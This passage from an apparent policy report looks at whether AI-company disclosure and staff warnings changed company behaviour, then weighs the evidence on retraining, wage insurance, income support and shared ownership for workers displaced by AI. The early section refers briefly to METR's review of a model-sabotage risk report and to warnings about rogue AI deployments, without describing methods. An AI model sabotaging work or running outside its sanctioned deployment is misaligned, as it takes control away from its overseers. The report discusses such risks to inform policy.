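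The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators. These protections would therefore not cover Coxon's public warning or an employee's unauthorised disclosure to METR. A product engineer who found a dangerous flaw might not qualify either, if managing such risks was not part of the job. Other employment laws may cover some of these people, but someone deciding whether to speak would probably need a lawyer to find out.

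### Whether disclosure changed what companies did

METR's reviews have most clearly affected the reports it reviews. After METR reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version in March (METR, 2026). A revision that improves a report's argument lets readers judge the risk more accurately, but no public evidence shows that this one changed how Anthropic trained or released a model.

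METR warned about rogue deployments before the Hugging Face attack, but the warning did not prevent it. OpenAI announced its August slowdown eight days before the investigation was published, so its publication cannot have caused the slowdown.

Staff may have had more influence. Within days of Coxon's warning, Amodei publicly called for a slower pace and promised embedded evaluators. CNBC connects the two, although the summer's security breaches were also putting pressure on him. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown. If these warnings helped prompt Amodei's promise, they also helped METR's team get access it had not had before. Public criticism also seems to have led OpenAI to change its exit terms in 2024 and Google to promise in 2026 not to enforce its clause. All of these decisions made risks easier to discover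 but did not directly reduce them.

#### The price of candour

A company that discloses its faults gives critics material that a secretive rival withholds. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had published an argument and asked for a review.

Economists have an argument that staying silent about its risk should not help a company. Suppose five companies have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the public knows this range but not which company has which risk. If all stay silent, the public assumes that each has the average risk of 3. The two safest companies gain by disclosing their risk, which raises the average for the rest to 4. The company with a risk of 3 then gains by disclosing, followed by the company with a risk of 4. Only the most dangerous company stays silent, so the public can work out its risk anyway.

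This requires the public to know that each company has the information and to be able to check what it discloses. Neither condition holds well for AI developers. When a company is silent, the public cannot tell whether it is hiding a gap in its classifiers or never looked for one. If customers and journalists punish every disclosed fault, companies have a reason to search less thoroughly for faults.

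Anthropic has not obviously suffered for its openness. Mowshowitz's opinion of the company improved after he read its August report, and Anthropic leads the main outside rankings of safety practices. But readers like him are a small part of its market. Rules that apply to all developers make candour less of a disadvantage by requiring quieter companies to answer the same questions, as SB 53 begins to do.

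## Retraining workers for an economy with advanced AI

Retraining is meant to help people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. It does not make a dangerous system easier to control, so a company cannot make up for weak safeguards by funding more retraining.

AI developers have several reasons to offer retraining. When it launched its first certification courses, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could not eliminate the disruption AI would cause but could help people prepare. Training also serves the companies' interests. People who learn to use AI at work may become customers, and Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are all trying to relieve a shortage of the workers who build AI infrastructure. These motives may influence which skills a course teaches, though they do not make the course worse.

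Researchers can test retraining in randomised trials, which is an advantage over most of the other measures. They offer places to randomly chosen applicants, then compare the later earnings of the two groups, those offered a place and those who missed out.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI runs a free online learning platform called the Academy. In October 2025, the company reported that over 2 million Americans had engaged with the platform, which could mean anything from finishing a course to watching one video. OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Its basic course runs inside ChatGPT, which acts as the tutor and gives feedback on practice tasks. Walmart, John Deere, Accenture and other employers are piloting the course.

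Chaya Nayak, testifying for OpenAI before a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that skills create opportunity only when they lead to jobs. OpenAI is therefore building a platform to connect the people it certifies with employers. The platform could also show whether those people get hired, but the launch announcement for the courses gives no results on jobs or pay. It does say that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without, but this is a correlation, and people in well-paid office jobs may have more reason to learn about AI.

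In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) combined its donations and training under the name Microsoft Elevate. It promised schools, colleges and nonprofits over $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, without saying how much would be cash. It also promised to help 20 million people earn an AI credential within two years. In a November update on the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft described programmes that will train more than 250,000 students and education staff and 55,000 government employees. These figures are for people to be trained and don't show how many found better jobs. Microsoft also funds academic research on what AI credentials are worth in the labour market, which could eventually provide that evidence.

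*Growing the next generation of American workers* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google has provided over $1 billion in training worldwide since 2022 and says it has helped more than 100 million people. IVMF's *Google Announces a $75M AI Opportunity Fund and New Course* (2024) describes an earlier American fund that aimed to teach AI skills to a million people. In June 2026 Google added $50 million to help prepare 300,000 electricians, welders and other tradespeople through unions and contractors' associations.

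Google's charitable arm spent over $150 million on digital skills in Europe in five years, and Google has published some results. *Google.org Future of Work* (Ateh, 2026) reports that one programme for mid-career workers placed 83% of participants in jobs. It gives no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many would have found work anyway.

In a trial of Project Quest, a healthcare training programme in Texas, about 46% of the people offered a place earned more than $15 an hour six years after applying, compared with 34% of those not offered one. The offer therefore raised the share by about 12 percentage points. A report with only the first figure would have made the programme look about four times as effective as it was.

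Anthropic mainly funds research on what would help workers. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* reported that its Economic Futures Program would begin with 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total. In June 2026 the company announced it would expand this into a $200 million fund. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and invites trials of retraining. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a promising programme to see whether it still works. Anthropic has also promised $150 million for an early-career fellowship, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

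### Trials of retraining

The Workforce Investment Act, which Congress replaced in 2014, funded job-search help, career counselling and training for Americans who were poor or had lost their jobs. The research organisation Mathematica evaluated these services in a large randomised trial. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites that evaluation as evidence that intensive services, such as counselling and help with job searches, raise earnings modestly. That finding does not show that the training worked.

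Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants. Most had low incomes and no college degree. The researchers compared everyone offered a place, including dropouts, with everyone refused one, so the results were not inflated by counting only people who finished.

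In the year after training, people offered a place earned 14% to 38% more than those not offered one. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years, and the gains were still 12% to 34% at the latest count. These gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, since the effect on whether people had a job tended to fade. The gains were larger than those in the Workforce Investment Act trial.

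Providers' results varied widely around the average. One of the four evaluations, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at four organisations. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) states that it enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013. According to New York City (2016), the most effective provider raised earnings by 26% and another did not raise them at all. A government that copies the model could therefore get either result.

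These trials mostly involved people trying to move up from low-paid work. Workers whose occupations are disappearing may have more to lose. The best long-term evidence on them comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that offers training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring.

Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for retraining help, and some investigators were more lenient than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses these differences to compare similar workers who were and were not approved, in data on about 300,000 people. Those approved earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 of income while training.

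The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Hyman thinks the new skills became obsolete, and part of his evidence is that the gains faded only in states where courses were short. He estimates the programme's annual rate of return at 0% to 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound because many approved workers never used the help.

An earlier evaluation, from 2012, was more negative. It compared people in the programme with similar unemployed people who had not joined, and followed both groups for four years. But the participants finished training during a severe recession, by which time the comparison group may already have found work. The two groups may also have differed in ways the data did not record. Hyman's method accounts for such differences better, so his estimate deserves more weight.

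### What distinguished the successful programmes

The industry-specific programmes screened applicants. Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for jobs in information technology, required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Others tested reading and mathematics, or required applicants to attend interviews and pass a drug test.

The researchers randomly divided applicants who had already passed the screening, so screening alone cannot explain the results. But it may have helped employers trust the graduates. It also limits who the results apply to, since a programme that works for motivated applicants with basic skills may not work for everyone laid off from a call centre.

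The programmes also taught skills that many employers recognise. At Per Scholas, 54% of those offered a place earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of those not offered one. Katz and colleagues explain that companies may provide too little of this training because a company that pays to teach a widely useful skill loses part of its investment if the worker leaves for a competitor. Outside programmes can teach such skills without that risk.

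OpenAI's certificate could become useful in the same way if employers accept it. But if 10 million people hold a basic certificate, it will do little to set an applicant apart. Per Scholas gave 15 weeks of training for particular jobs, a much stronger signal to employers than a general introduction to AI tools.

Close links with employers were the other common feature. Staff found out which jobs were hard to fill, designed courses around them, and vouched for graduates who lacked the usual background. Year Up, a programme for young adults, included a six-month internship. A Milwaukee programme run by employers and unions designed courses of two to eight weeks at employers' request. Retraining is easier when workers already have a job to move into, as did the engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work.

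The effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of help with finding a job. Two of the WorkAdvance providers initially tried to place people in jobs straight away, then switched to training more of them first. Katz and colleagues found evidence that the training mattered, but they call it only suggestive. Google's programme for tradespeople comes closest to the successful model, because unions and employers run the courses and many of the courses lead to recognised apprenticeships.

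### What it costs and how long the gain must last

Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services that the comparison group used elsewhere. Over five years, people offered a place earned a total of $28,661 more than the others, or an average of $5,732 a year. The benefit left after paying for the programme is

net gain = yearly gain × years it lasts − cost

| How long the gain lasts | Extra earnings | Net gain |
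|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $2,866 | −$1,593 |
| 1 year | $5,732 | $1,273 |
| 2 years | $11,464 | $7,005 |
| 5 years, as measured | $28,661 | $24,202 |

At the average rate, the programme pays for itself after a little over nine months. This calculation spreads the gain evenly, but people usually earn less while they are training, so the break-even point actually comes later. Per Scholas was also the best of the four WorkAdvance providers. St. Nick's Alliance cost $7,527 per person and hardly raised earnings, so it would not recover its cost in any realistic length of time.

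The companies spend far less per person than the programmes that worked.

| Programme | Spending per person | Measured effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Google's training worldwide since 2022 | About $10 | No comparison group |
| Google's AI Opportunity Fund, 2024 target | $75 | No comparison group |
| Google's skilled trades programme, 2026 target | $167 | Too early |
| Per Scholas | $4,459 | 26% higher in the second year |
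| Project Quest | About $10,500 | 15% higher in the eleventh year |
| Year Up | $23,135 | 34% higher in the fifth year |

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its grants often go to courses that others also fund. A cheap course can also be worth taking if it saves someone an hour a week. But $10 does not pay for months of teaching and help finding a job, so the trials are not evidence that courses on this scale raise pay. Training a million people at Per Scholas's cost would take about $4.5 billion, and all of them would need jobs afterward.

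### Workers whose jobs AI can do

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined people leaving occupations whose tasks AI could perform, such as customer service and office work. It used federal training programme records from 2012 to 2023 to match people in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only help with their job search.

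In the three quarters after training, workers from occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, or roughly 14%. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for highly exposed jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for workers from exposed occupations.

In a later version, Hyman and colleagues extended the data to 2024. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and to a smaller extent to courses in skills that complement AI.

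This is a warning for programmes that steer people towards jobs AI may soon be able to do. The study does not test courses like OpenAI's, because it classifies jobs by how much of the work AI could do, not by whether trainees learned to use AI. Someone who took an AI course and then became a nurse would be classified by the nursing job, not the course.

The study also has weaknesses. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who seem more likely to succeed, based on factors missing from the records. Nine months is too short to tell whether the gain will last, and the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance faded over ten years. Only 22% of the training records included the necessary occupation codes, although the researchers found few differences between people whose records had the codes and people whose records did not.

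In the first version of the study, most of the gain came from years when employers were struggling to fill jobs. If retraining works best in such years, it may be least effective when many people need it. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes do better when unemployment is high, so the question is open.

Another risk is that, in a weak job market, a trained person may get a job that somebody else would have had. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with job searches had this effect where unemployment was high but not where it was low. When this happens, a trial can exaggerate the benefit to society, because the comparison group includes some of the people who lost out.

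### How much need there is so far

The evidence that many Americans have already lost their jobs to AI is weak. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July 2026 and found no significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment.

Young workers may be an exception. Anthropic says in its framework that employment growth has been weaker in recent years for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. It cites a 2025 Stanford University paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, and a 2026 study that McCrory co-wrote.

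The two findings are compatible, because a serious problem for a small group hardly changes the national figure. If young people in exposed occupations make up 1% of the workforce and a tenth of them lose their jobs, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But AI may not be the reason hiring slowed in these occupations. Employers often cut junior hiring first when borrowing becomes expensive or after they have expanded too quickly, and both may have happened in some of the most exposed industries.

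If AI reduces hiring of young people, ordinary retraining may not suit them, because they have no old occupation to leave and lack a first job where they can gain experience. Anthropic's research fund invites trials of apprenticeships and mentoring for people whose junior tasks AI has taken over, which is closer to what young people would need.

### If AI can also do the new jobs

Retraining depends on there being other work that people can do better or more cheaply than AI. If AI improves faster than people can retrain, a worker may finish a course just as AI becomes able to do the new job. The calculation for Per Scholas shows that a programme that repays its cost many times over in five years would lose money if the job disappeared after six months.

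Per Scholas also illustrates both the danger and a possible answer. It trains people for IT, and computing is one of the fields where people already use AI most. But it has adapted its training before, from mainly computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised trainees' earnings substantially both times. It had years to make that change, and may have much less time to adapt to AI.

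People may keep an advantage in care, teaching and skilled trades for longer than in other work. But if millions of people retrain for the same few occupations, they will compete with one another and wages could fall. Governments could pay for more teachers and carers, as Anthropic suggests, but the number of jobs would then depend on public spending.

Anthropic largely accepts the objection. Its framework says that realistic combinations of retraining and job matching may fail to maintain full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. According to Fortune, Amodei argued in June that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. These are striking admissions from a company that sells AI, though saying that governments must act can also shift attention from what the company itself does.

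#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job after a layoff. If a worker goes from $60,000 a year to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the loss, the worker receives $7,500 a year for a limited time. The insurance encourages people to return to work sooner, and it does not require anyone to guess which skills employers will want.

Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance increased employment enough to pay for itself, through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance helps only workers who can find another job, so it does not help if AI can do nearly all jobs.

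#### Income support

Anthropic would support people who have not found new jobs by lengthening unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment is high, and by adding monthly payments for those whose benefits have run out. Anthropic thinks a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) might become necessary if unemployment passed all historical peaks. It lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use among the possible ways to pay for this, but has not endorsed a particular one.

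Some proposals would also slow the loss of jobs. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules to manage how quickly companies replace workers. It wants the rules to cover every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. It made the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause development.

#### Shared ownership

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes proposals for public wealth funds and broad share ownership, which would give people part of the profits from AI even if they no longer earned wages. Anthropic proposes extending the investment accounts that the US government opens for newborn children, starting with young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI. Account holders could spend some of the money on retraining or moving house.

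Such an account, opened with $5,000 and growing at 7% a year, would hold about $9,800 after ten years, far less than a year's pay. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts could not make up for job losses that happen soon, and proposes combining them with income support.

Anthropic also wants the accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies. The public would then benefit if those companies did well, but voters who depended on AI profits might become less willing to support rules that slowed the companies down. A broader range of investments could reduce this conflict, but it would also give people a smaller share of any gains from AI.
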